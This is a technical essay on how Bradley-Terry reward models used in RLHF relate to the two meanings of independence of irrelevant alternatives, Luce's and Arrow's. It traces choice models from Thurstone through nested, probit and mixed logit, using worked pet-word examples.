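# Distributional preference models and independence of irrelevant alternatives in Bradley-Terry-based learning

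## Reward models, choice probabilities and two meanings of independence

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. AI developers use these numbers to train chatbots. The reward model learns from comparisons: people read several responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and a statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model converts their judgements into scores, one for each response. The formula also assumes what choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), roughly that the comparison between two options does not depend on what else is available. People who judge responses often disagree, and since 2023 researchers have been building distributional preference models, which replace the single score with a probability distribution to represent that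 disagreement. Whether this also solves the problem with IIA depends on which of two quite different properties the term refers to.

### From comparisons to a tuned language model

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained a reward model on them. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement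 learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

Each pair becomes a record of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset: asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores under which the recorded choices, taken together, are as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). In practice the training program minimises the average of

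−ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

where r is the score, x the prompt, w the preferred response, l the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred response already scores one point higher, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Each pair enters as a separate term, with no label for the person who judged it. A contractor's ranking of nine responses reveals something about how one person's preferences among them are related, but the loss doesn't use that information once the ranking is split into 36 separate terms.

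Tuning the language model then means maximising

average reward − τ × KL(tuned model, reference model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is only accurate near the responses it has seen, and a language model under unlimited pressure will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Other methods have appeared since 2022, some of which skip the separate reward model, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry loss as the most common objective for reward models.

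### The formula and the noise behind it

Fix a prompt and write u(a) for the score of response a. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that an annotator prefers a to b at

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

which is the same as σ(u(a) − u(b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 0.41 gives 60%. When the annotator picks one favourite from a larger set S of options, the natural extension is

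P(a | S) = e^u(a) / (sum of e^u(c) over all c in S).

Economists call this model the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it a softmax over scores. It is also called the Luce model. Applying it repeatedly, first to choose the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on, gives probabilities for full rankings. This extension is called the Plackett-Luce model.

The exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula follow from a random utility model, in which each chooser draws a utility for every option and picks the highest. The utility of a is u(a) + ε(a), a common part plus noise. The derivation, which Heckman (2023) works through in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, assumes that the noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^−x). If the noise on a is t, option b loses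 whenever its noise is below t + u(a) − u(b), and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of this. Averaging over t gives 1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))), and multiplying top and bottom by e^u(a) produces the Bradley-Terry formula. The same calculation extends to larger sets because the highest of several independent Gumbel utilities is itself Gumbel, centred on the logarithm of the sum of e^u over those options. A choice among ten options can therefore be treated as a choice between a and the best of the other nine.

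The converse also holds. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), the economist Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that the logit formula implies Gumbel noise (which the book calls extreme value). Heckman notes that the proof needs a technical condition on the noise. Anyone who adopts the formula for choices from sets of every size therefore also assumes that the noise is Gumbel and independent.

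The source of this noise is less clear. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychological tradition took individual choice to be inherently random, so the same person might choose differently tomorrow. McFadden took each person's choice to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about people and options. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the second reading with a language model that recommends dinner recipes, in which each recipe has a basic appeal and each diner adds fixed personal tastes. Both readings lead to the same formula and predicted shares.

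### What a single score leaves out

Suppose 60% of judgements favour response a over response b. A Bradley-Terry reward model represents this only as a score gap of 0.41. The 60% could come from people who are all slightly unsure and each choose a with probability 0.6, or from two camps, 60% who always choose a and 40% who always choose b. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because people in the first population would repeat their answer only 52% of the time, while those in the second always would. Reward modelling data seldom contain such repeats, and the loss would not use that information anyway.

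Tuning the language model towards a does little harm to anyone in the first population, but in the second it gives two people in five a response that they firmly reject. Xu and colleagues describe a simplified version of the second case, in which a model writes political commentary for conservatives and liberals, and each reader values only commentary from their own side.

Real disagreement is large enough for this to matter in practice. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An 84/16 split on every pair would produce that figure, and so would unanimity on 45% of pairs with an even split on the rest. In either case, the figure doesn't show whether the people on the losing side were wavering or certain. Predictive accuracy doesn't show this either. In a cross-validation experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors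 they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as one contractor agreed with another. A model that gives each response a single score can reach that accuracy without representing how the contractors were divided.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) contains the same criticism, that one reward function cannot always summarise annotators faithfully when they differ. A modest repair is to multiply the scores by a reliability factor β for each annotator. But when β is above zero, it only changes how firmly a person follows the common ordering, so the model still cannot represent someone who holds the opposite view.

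A fuller repair gives each type of person a separate reward function, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does. A person of type i then prefers a to b with probability σ(r_i(a) − r_i(b)). The population's split is an average of these probabilities, and an average of Bradley-Terry models does not behave like a Bradley-Terry model with averaged scores. If a leads b by 4 points for 60% of people and trails by 4 for the other 40%, its average lead is 0.8. But a is chosen 59.6% of the time overall, and a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to that split gives a lead of only 0.39. The fitted lead summarizes people's choices and does not measure their average strength of preference.

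A single score is a point estimate. Distributional preference models instead output a distribution over possible utilities for each response, described for instance by a centre and a width. A divisive response can then have a wider distribution than a bland one with the same centre. Under the random utility reading, the Bradley-Terry model already places a distribution around every score, but these distributions all have the same Gumbel shape and are independent of each other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a reward model that outputs distributions.

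### Luce's IIA and Arrow's IIA

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated his version of independence for choice probabilities. For any options a and b, and any two sets S and T that both contain them,

P(a | S) / P(b | S) = P(a | T) / P(b | T).

The multinomial logit satisfies this because the sum in the denominator is the same for a and b and cancels, leaving the ratio e^(u(a) − u(b)) whatever the other options are. Heckman also derives the converse. If all choice probabilities are positive and the ratio does not depend on the other options, then some set of scores reproduces the probabilities through the logit formula.

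A new option must take its share from the existing options in proportion to their previous shares. If a and b split 60 to 40 and a third option attracts a quarter of choosers, the model leaves a with 45% and b with 30%. That may be reasonable when the new option resembles neither a nor b, but it is wrong when the new option is nearly identical to b, such as a blue bus when b is a red bus.

Luce's condition still constrains reward models trained on pairs, even though a pair offers no larger set of options to compare with, because it requires Bradley-Terry odds to multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. Now suppose three people rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, best first. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the odds of A against C are 1 to 2 instead of 4 to 1, and no set of scores can reproduce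 this pattern. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles, along with differences among annotators, as ways in which human preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption.

The economist Kenneth Arrow was concerned with something else, namely rules that turn many people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the framework. There is a fixed set of options and a fixed group of people. A profile R lists how each person ranks the options, and a social welfare function f assigns a collective ranking f(R) to every profile. Arrow's IIA requires the following:

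If every person ranks a against b the same way in profile R as in profile R′, then f(R) and f(R′) rank a against b the same way.

Suppose the same three people change their rankings from those above to BAC, CAB and BCA. Everybody has moved B, but the first person still prefers A to C and the other two still prefer C to A. A rule that satisfies Arrow's IIA must therefore rank A and C the same way in both cases. Majority voting on each pair satisfies IIA because it uses only people's preferences between those two options, but it produces a cycle on the first set of rankings and therefore no overall ranking.

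That failure is an instance of Arrow's theorem. With three or more options, no rule can produce a ranking from every possible profile, respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator and also satisfy IIA. Every rule has to give up at least one of these conditions, so breaking Arrow's IIA does not by itself make a rule defective. Some critics doubt that the condition is desirable. Gerry Mackie's example is the 2000 United States presidential election, in which IIA would prevent the collective ranking of Gore and Bush from reflecting anybody's opinion of Nader, although Nader was on the ballot. Defenders such as Iain McLean answer that using such information gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences.

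| | Luce's IIA | Arrow's IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | a model of choice | a rule for combining rankings |
| Constant | the choosers | the set of options |
| Changing | which options are on offer | how the choosers rank the options |
| Must not change | the ratio of two choice probabilities | the collective ranking of two options |

The same name sometimes refers to a third condition, that one person's choices stay consistent when options are removed. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) call this condition contraction in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*.

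The Bradley-Terry formula alone can satisfy or violate Luce's IIA but not Arrow's, because it describes choosers and doesn't combine their rankings. Arrow's IIA becomes relevant when the formula is fitted to many people's judgements, since the fitting procedure returns one score per response, and hence one ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the point that when annotators differ, the logit becomes an assumption about social choice, and reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) identifies the resulting ranking with the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average probability of winning a comparison with the others in the pool. So a reward model can have Luce's IIA built into its formula without this settling whether its ranking satisfies Arrow's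 IIA.

This raises three questions for reward learning. Does learning with the Bradley-Terry model violate IIA when annotators disagree, and in which of the two senses? If it does, can a model avoid the violation by recording the disagreement as a distribution for each response? If not, which kinds of data or other learning methods would avoid it?

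## 1927 to 1960: the Bradley-Terry model, Luce's axiom and Debreu's objection

Psychologists modelled comparisons between pairs for decades before Luce stated his condition about larger sets. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities for which there is no instrument, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample or a child's drawing. One observer can give different answers about the same two samples on different occasions. Thurstone explained this by proposing that the impression each sample makes fluctuates, and that the observer prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. He assumed that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution.

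Let u(a) be the typical impression of a, s_a the spread of its fluctuations, and r the correlation between the fluctuations of a and b. Thurstone's law is then

P(a over b) = Φ( (u(a) − u(b)) / √(s_a² + s_b² − 2·r·s_a·s_b) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The correlation is positive if, for example, an observer in a generous mood rates both samples higher than usual. It is negative if a fine sample makes the one beside it look worse.

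Thurstone would have liked a separate correlation for every pair, but saw that this made the problem insoluble. Each pair gives one observed percentage and adds one unknown correlation, and the scores and spreads are also unknown, so the unknowns always outnumber the observations. With a single correlation for all pairs, five samples are enough, since they give ten percentages for nine unknowns. His simplest version, Case V, which he thought suitable for rather coarse measurement, assumes equal spreads and zero correlation, so only the scores have to be estimated.

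He also considered pooling the judgements of many people who each compare a pair once. He thought it was safe to assume a normal distribution for such a group unless it was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of the sample. Two camps of annotators with fixed and opposite preferences would be split in this way.

The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's uses a normal one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in a study of chess, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Statisticians often replace each score u(a) with a positive strength v(a) = e^(u(a)). In his later survey *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable areas of application.

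Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations of the Bradley-Terry formula, most of which involve only pairs. One starts by requiring that the items' win totals contain all the information in the data about their strengths. A statistician can therefore use the model for pairs without assuming anything about how people choose among three or more options.

### From Luce's axiom to the softmax

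Luce supplied such a view in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. He imagined a choice in two stages, in which someone who faces a full set of options T first narrows it down to a smaller set S and then picks from S. His choice axiom requires, for every option a in S,

P(a | T) = P(S | T) × P(a | S),

where P(S | T) is the total probability of choosing something in S when all of T is on offer. The chance of ending up with a is then the same whichever smaller set the person considers on the way. Luce argued for this only in the case of simple decisions. As Hamilton and colleagues note, he accepted that in complex ones the result probably depends on the intermediate categories.

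The axiom is equivalent to the constant-ratio condition, provided that all choice probabilities are above zero, and the softmax follows in a few lines. By the ratio condition, P(a | S) / P(b | S) equals P(a | T) / P(b | T) for any a and b in S. Hold b fixed and add up both sides over every a in S. The probabilities P(a | S) sum to 1, so

1 / P(b | S) = (sum of P(a | T) over all a in S) / P(b | T).

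Turning both sides upside down gives

P(b | S) = P(b | T) / (sum of P(a | T) over all a in S).

The right-hand side contains only probabilities of choosing from the full set. Each option has one such number, whatever S is, so call it the option's value, v(a) = P(a | T). Then

P(b | S) = v(b) / (sum of v(a) over all a in S),

and every choice probability is proportional to the value of the option. Writing u(a) = ln v(a) turns this into the softmax, and with two options in S it is the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying all the values by the same constant changes nothing.

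The axiom is a very strong assumption, because people's choices from the full set determine their choices from every smaller set. According to a tribute on Decision Science News, Luce offered it as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct account of choice, and deliberately left out the similarity between options.

### Why the noise must be Gumbel

Luce showed in 1959 that his axiom and Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions lead to almost the same predictions for pairs, and he asked which distribution of noise would make the two agree exactly. Yellott (1977) reports in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that the psychologists Holman and Marley found that Gumbel noise does so for sets of every size.

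Their proof treats a choice as a comparison of random waiting times. If Y is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with average 1, then −ln Y has the standard Gumbel distribution. The utility u(a) − ln Y(a) is highest for the option with the lowest Y(a) / v(a), which is an exponential waiting time with average 1 / v(a). It is as if each option had an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, sooner on average if the option's value is higher, and the person chose the option whose clock rang first. If the clocks are independent, the chance that a's clock rings first is v(a) divided by the sum of all the values, which is Luce's rule.

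Yellott considered models in which the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, and the chance of winning a pair rises continuously with the gap in scores. He proved that such a model agrees with Luce's axiom for all choices from three or more options only if the noise is Gumbel, with any location and scale. McFadden's 1974 proof and Yellott's first proof, from 1971, had needed extra conditions on the noise.

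The theorem fails for pairs alone. Comparisons of two options reveal only the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. Luce's rule requires that difference to be logistic. Gumbel noise meets this requirement, but so does another distribution that the statistician R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. Yellott remarks that nobody would base a theory of choice on Laha's distribution, since its formula fills at least a page. Still, because it exists, no amount of pair data can establish that the noise is Gumbel.

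Suppose people's choices of the best option obey Luce's axiom, and they use the same utilities to pick the worst. Their worst choices then break the axiom unless all the options are equally good, because the Gumbel curve is lopsided and its mirror image is not a Gumbel curve. With only two options, this makes no difference, since rejecting one means choosing the other.

Yellott also looked for a plausible requirement that would lead to Gumbel noise without assuming Luce's axiom. Suppose someone can choose a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk. If they are instead offered ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk, and can still take only one drink, the chance that they choose coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. With Gumbel noise, each drink now has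 ten clocks instead of one, so the total values all grow by the same factor and the shares do not change.

The copies don't change the chance of choosing each drink here because every drink has the same number of them. If the three drinks have equal values and the host adds only a second cup of coffee, Luce's rule raises the chance of choosing coffee from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Debreu's objection and the three pets

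The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book, before the example of the red and blue buses appeared. As Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu's choice model*, Debreu's own example consisted of the Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor.

Suppose a listener picks Debussy over either version of the Beethoven 60% of the time and does not care who conducts. Debussy then has 1.5 times the value of each Beethoven version, so Luce's rule gives it a probability of 1.5 / 3.5, or about 43%, when all three are on offer. Under the rule, adding a second version of the Beethoven makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

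Xu and colleagues have a version of the example made of text. Three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline", each guess a person's favourite pet. Half of the people love dogs and half love cats, and the cat lovers pick at random between the two words for their animal. A logit model with equal scores is right about the pair and wrong about the set of three:

| Messages on offer | Logit model with equal scores | The actual population |
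|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| dog, cat, feline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

"Feline" is a synonym for "cat", so adding it should reduce the share of "cat" and leave the share of "dog" unchanged. No scores fit both choices. The pair requires "dog" and "cat" to have equal scores, while the choice among three requires "dog" to score higher than "cat" by ln 2, about 0.69. A model with that difference would wrongly predict that two thirds of people prefer "dog" to "cat" in the pair. The error grows with the number of synonyms. With nine words for cats, equal scores leave "dog" with 10%.

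Merging "cat" and "feline" into one option makes Luce's axiom work in this example, but somebody has to decide beforehand which options count as duplicates, and similarity comes in degrees. For example, two chatbot responses can contain the same facts but differ a little in tone.

Under Luce's rule, "feline" has its own alarm clock, which sometimes rings before the one for "dog". But a cat lover likes "cat" and "feline" for the same reason, so their clocks should ring together, and adding "feline" would then not change the probability of choosing "dog". The mistake comes from the independence of the noise rather than its Gumbel shape, since with equal scores any independent, identically distributed noise gives each of three options a probability of 1/3, by symmetry. Thurstone's Case V therefore makes the same mistake with normal noise.

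Thurstone's full law allowed a high correlation between "cat" and "feline" and a low one between either word and "dog". A single correlation shared by every pair would not capture this difference because, as Yellott shows, it amounts to adding the same random quantity to every utility, which never changes which one is highest. He dropped the separate correlations because paired comparisons could not determine them, and economists restored them in choice models from the 1970s onward.

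### What pairs can test

Data consisting only of pairs can never test Luce's condition directly, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call the axiom vacuous for binary choice. What pairs can test is whether odds multiply, as the condition requires. Write p(a, b) for the probability that someone prefers a to b. If odds multiply, the odds of a against b, b against c, and c against a have a product of 1. This gives the product rule,

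p(a, b) p(b, c) p(c, a) = p(b, a) p(c, b) p(a, c).

The left side is the probability that three independent judgements form the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, and the right side is the probability of the opposite cycle. So cycles may occur, but the two directions must be equally likely.

Luce and Patrick Suppes proved in 1965 that the rule, if it holds for every three options, is also sufficient for some set of scores to reproduce all the pair probabilities. One such set takes any option o as a reference and defines v(a) as the odds of a against o. Applying the product rule to a, b and o then gives v(a) / v(b) as the odds of a against b.

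The Bradley-Terry model predicts comparisons that nobody has made by multiplying odds. If two thirds of people prefer a to b and two thirds prefer b to c, both odds are 2 to 1, so the model puts the odds of a against c at 4 to 1, a share of 4/5. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that these predictions become sensitive to small changes in the observed preferences when those preferences are close to unanimous. If 98% prefer a to b and 2% prefer b to c, the model predicts a 50/50 split between a and c. If the 98% rises to 99%, the predicted share for a rises to 67%.

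Suppose researchers then compare a with c and find that 80% prefer a. This result agrees with the Bradley-Terry model but is hardly evidence against the alternatives. If two thirds prefer a to b and two thirds prefer b to c, Thurstone's Case V predicts 80.6%. Even if the figures for those two pairs were exact, it would take about 21,000 comparisons of a with c for the gap between the two models' predictions to be twice the standard error of the observed percentage. A threshold model proposed by the biologist Richard Dawkins in 1969 predicts 77.8%. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's large collection of pair data very well.

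A divided population can produce a much larger discrepancy. If two thirds of people always rank the options a, b, c and the rest always rank them c, b, a, then two thirds prefer a to b and two thirds prefer b to c. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that four fifths prefer a to c, but only two thirds do. The two products are 4/27 and 2/27. The pairwise probabilities are therefore enough to refute the Bradley-Terry model. They also refute Luce's IIA, because choice probabilities that satisfy it for all sets must obey the product rule.

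Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. If people split evenly on every pair from "dog", "cat" and "feline", both products are 1/8 and a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores fits perfectly. The model's predictions are wrong only when people choose from all three.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the product rule to any mixture of sets for which there are data. A cycle may now pass through sets of different sizes, as long as each option appears in some set together with the next. For the pets, it can run from "dog" to "cat" in the pair and back again in the set of three, which requires

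P(dog | dog, cat) × P(cat | dog, cat, feline) = P(cat | dog, cat) × P(dog | dog, cat, feline).

The left side is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and the right side is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so these data refute Luce's rule. The rule can be tested only where a cycle passes through at least two different sets. A preference dataset with only two responses to each prompt contains no such cycle, so for each prompt some pair of scores exactly fits any split among the annotators.

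## 1970s to 2000: choice models that drop the axiom

Transport planners often need to predict choices among more than two options. A commuter may have a car, a train and two bus lines to choose from, and the planner wants to know which of these would lose passengers to a proposed third bus line. The logit model predicts that the new line would attract the same fraction of drivers as of bus passengers, even if it runs beside an existing bus line. From the 1970s onward, economists and psychologists developed models in which similar options compete more closely. The three pet messages are a convenient test of these models, which should give "dog" a probability of one half with or without "feline".

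### Nested logit

Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet (2020), in *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models*, trace the nested logit model to Ben-Akiva's work on travel demand in 1973 and McFadden's on the choice of where to live in 1978. The analyst first sorts the options into groups of close substitutes, called nests. Each nest N then has a value,

V(N) = (sum of e^(u(c)/k) over all c in N)^k,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower the more alike the options in the nest are. The chance of choosing something from N is V(N) divided by the total value of all the nests. Within N, the choice follows a softmax over u/k.

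Put "cat" and "feline" in one nest and "dog" in another, and set all three scores to zero. The nest of cats is worth (1 + 1)^k = 2^k and the nest with "dog" is worth 1, so

P(dog | dog, cat, feline) = 1 / (1 + 2^k).

This probability is 1/3 at k = 1, where the model reduces to plain logit. It rises to 41% at k = 1/2 and approaches 1/2 as k goes to 0. Without "feline", the cat nest has weight 1 and the probability is 1/2 for any k. The same scores therefore fit choices from both the pair and the set of three when k is near 0.

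Nested logit is still a random utility model with Gumbel noise on every option, but the noise on "cat" and the noise on "feline" now have a correlation of 1 − k². The probability that both stay below x is exp(−2^k e^−x), whereas independent noise would give exp(−2e^−x). The two words together therefore count as 2^k independent options instead of two.

Part of Luce's IIA still holds. The lecture notes *Generalized Extreme Value Models* show that the ratio of probabilities for two options in the same nest does not depend on any other option, and that the ratio for two options in different nests depends only on the options in those two nests. Adding "hamster" in its own nest leaves the odds of "dog" against "cat" at 1 to 1, while adding "feline" to the nest containing "cat" can raise them to 2 to 1. These results depend on how the analyst groups the options. If the analyst mistakenly puts "dog"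 with "cat" and leaves "feline" alone, a small k gives "feline" a probability of one half and "dog" one quarter, which is worse than the plain logit answer.

Ten options can be sorted into nests in 115,975 ways. Aboutaleb and colleagues note that analysts normally have to choose the nests in advance, and propose a method that searches the possible groupings. In *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) weaken Luce's IIA to allow for similarity between options, as revealed by people's choices, and derive an algorithm that identifies the nests from choice data.

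The data must include the right choice sets, though. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) gives the example of a seller who withdraws one juice for a day. Sales of another juice double, while sales of the other drinks rise by 20%. Under Luce's rule, sales of all the remaining drinks would rise by the same percentage, so the uneven response suggests that the two juices share a nest. A seller who never withdraws anything cannot observe this, so the paper treats choosing what to withdraw as an experimental design problem.

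### Elimination by aspects

Nests cannot overlap, which is awkward when options resemble each other in several ways. One chatbot response may share its facts with a second response and its tone with a third. In *Elimination by aspects*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1972) proposed a model that can represent such overlap. It treats each option as a collection of aspects, features that an option either has or lacks, and gives each aspect a weight. The chooser repeatedly picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it, until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share do not affect the choice, since they eliminate nothing.

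Give "dog" one aspect of weight 1. Let "cat" and "feline" share an aspect of weight 1 − t, and give each an aspect of its own with weight t. Against "cat" alone, "dog" has weight 1 out of 2 and wins half the time. When all three are on offer, the total weight is 1 + (1 − t) + t + t, and "dog" wins only if its aspect comes up first, so

P(dog | dog, cat, feline) = 1 / (2 + t).

The answer is Luce's 1/3 when the two words for a cat have nothing in common (t = 1) and 1/2 when they have everything in common (t = 0). The formula agrees with nested logit when t = 2^k − 1.

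Elimination by aspects chooses among the options' features, or aspects, at random according to their weights, then eliminates every option that lacks the chosen aspect. Being a word for a cat is a single aspect, so adding synonyms for "cat" doesn't make it more likely to be chosen. If it is chosen first, "dog" is eliminated and the remaining choice is between "cat" and "feline". The drawback is the number of possible aspects, since any group of options smaller than the full set could share one, and ten options form 1,022 such groups.

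### Correlated probit

The correlated probit model extends Thurstone's full law to sets of any size by giving the utilities a joint normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each option and a correlation for each pair.

Let D, C and F be the utilities of "dog", "cat" and "feline". Give them equal means and variances of 1, and let C and F have correlation c while D is independent of both. "Dog" wins when D − C and D − F are both positive. Each difference has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + c, of which 1 comes from D, which is in both, and c from the link between C and F. Their correlation is therefore (1 + c)/2. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), so

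P(dog | dog, cat, feline) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + c)/2) / (2π).

This again runs from 1/3 at c = 0 to 1/2 at c = 1. Because a nested logit with parameter k has a correlation of 1 − k², the two models can be compared at the same correlation:

| Correlation between "cat" and "feline" | P(dog), correlated probit | P(dog), nested logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| 0.9 | 44.9% | 44.5% |
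| 0.99 | 48.4% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Correlation across options solves the duplicate problem, but only when it is very high. At a correlation of 0.9, the share for "dog" is still five percentage points too low. Correlation changes the answer by almost 17 points, while replacing the Gumbel curve with a normal one changes it by about half a point at most.

Independent noise can reproduce the right answer in this example if its width differs between options, but it then fails when "dog" is duplicated instead. Suppose the noise on the words for cats is narrow, while the utility of "dog" is either far above or far below theirs, each with probability 1/2. "Dog" then wins half the time however many words for cats there are. If the options are instead "dog", "hound" and "cat", and "hound" has the same wide, independent noise as "dog", at least one of the dog words is far above "cat" with probability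 3/4. The probability of choosing "cat" therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

Correlated probit doesn't require sorting options into nests, but it has a correlation for each pair of options, so ten options have 45. For larger sets, the choice probabilities are integrals that a computer must approximate. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, attributed the model's limited use to these integrals. Simulation methods have since made it more practical, and Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study how to learn it from preference data.

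### Mixed logit

Mixed logit obtains correlation from differences between people. Each person follows a logit model with their own scores, and the population's choice probability is the average,

P(a | S) = sum over types i of w_i × e^u_i(a) / (sum of e^u_i(c) over all c in S),

where w_i is the share of people of type i. In the version that economists use most, an option has a list of attributes, such as a car's price and range, and a person's score for it is a weighted sum of these attributes. The weights vary from person to person, often according to a normal distribution, and an integral replaces the sum over types. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, date the model to two papers of 1980, by Boyd and Mellman and by Cardell and Dunbar.

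For the pets, take two equal groups. Dog lovers score "dog" at 3 and both words for a cat at 0, and cat lovers do the reverse. The logit formula gives:

| | dog | cat | feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog lovers, two messages | 95.3% | 4.7% | |
| Dog lovers, three messages | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Cat lovers, two messages | 4.7% | 95.3% | |
| Cat lovers, three messages | 2.4% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Everyone, two messages | 50% | 50% | |
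| Everyone, three messages | 46.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Adding "feline" lowers the share of "dog" from 50% to about 47%, whereas plain logit would lower it to 33%. Luce's IIA still holds exactly within each group. The odds of "dog" against "cat" are about 20 to 1 among dog lovers and 1 to 20 among cat lovers, with or without "feline". Only the population as a whole violates the axiom, as its odds shift from even to about 1.75 to 1 in favor of "dog". This happens because most people who choose "feline" are cat lovers who would otherwise have chosen "cat", so "feline" takes most of its share from "cat".

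Across the population, the utilities are correlated even though the Gumbel noise is independent. People who score "cat" highly also score "feline" highly, so these two utilities have a correlation of 0.58, and each has a correlation of −0.58 with "dog". A mixture would not help if people's scores did not vary in this way. If people share the same scores and differ only in how decisively they follow them, as in the training method proposed in *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), three options with equal scores are still each chosen a third of the time.

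"Dog" still loses three points because the duplicate problem remains within each group. Hahn, Hausman and Lustig (2017), in *Specification Test on Mixed Logit Models*, observe that IIA continues to hold for each individual in a mixed logit. A dog lover who occasionally picks a word for a cat therefore does so more often when there are two such words. The effect is smaller when preferences are stronger. With a utility gap of 1 between liked and disliked options, "dog" falls to 36.6% when "feline" is added, but with a gap of 5 it falls only to 49.5%.

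Mixed logit also predicts repeated choices. For each type of person, the probability of a given series of choices is the product of that type's logit probabilities, and the model averages these products over types. In the example with a gap of 3, someone who picked "dog" over "cat" once has a 91% probability of doing so again. A single logit model with equal scores gives 50%, because its probabilities don't depend on a person's earlier choices.

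### What McFadden and Train proved

The gap can be made as large as one likes, and this is the main idea behind a theorem by McFadden and Train. It states that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model, under these conditions:

- There is an upper limit on the number of options in a set.
- The recorded attributes of options and people stay within bounded ranges (formally, compact sets), and no two options in a set have the same recorded attributes, even in the limit.
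- Utility is a bounded, continuous function of the recorded attributes and of hidden random factors, which themselves vary continuously with the attributes.
- Ties for the highest utility have probability zero.

For any tolerance, some mixed logit then comes within that tolerance of the true choice probabilities for all people and all choice sets at once.

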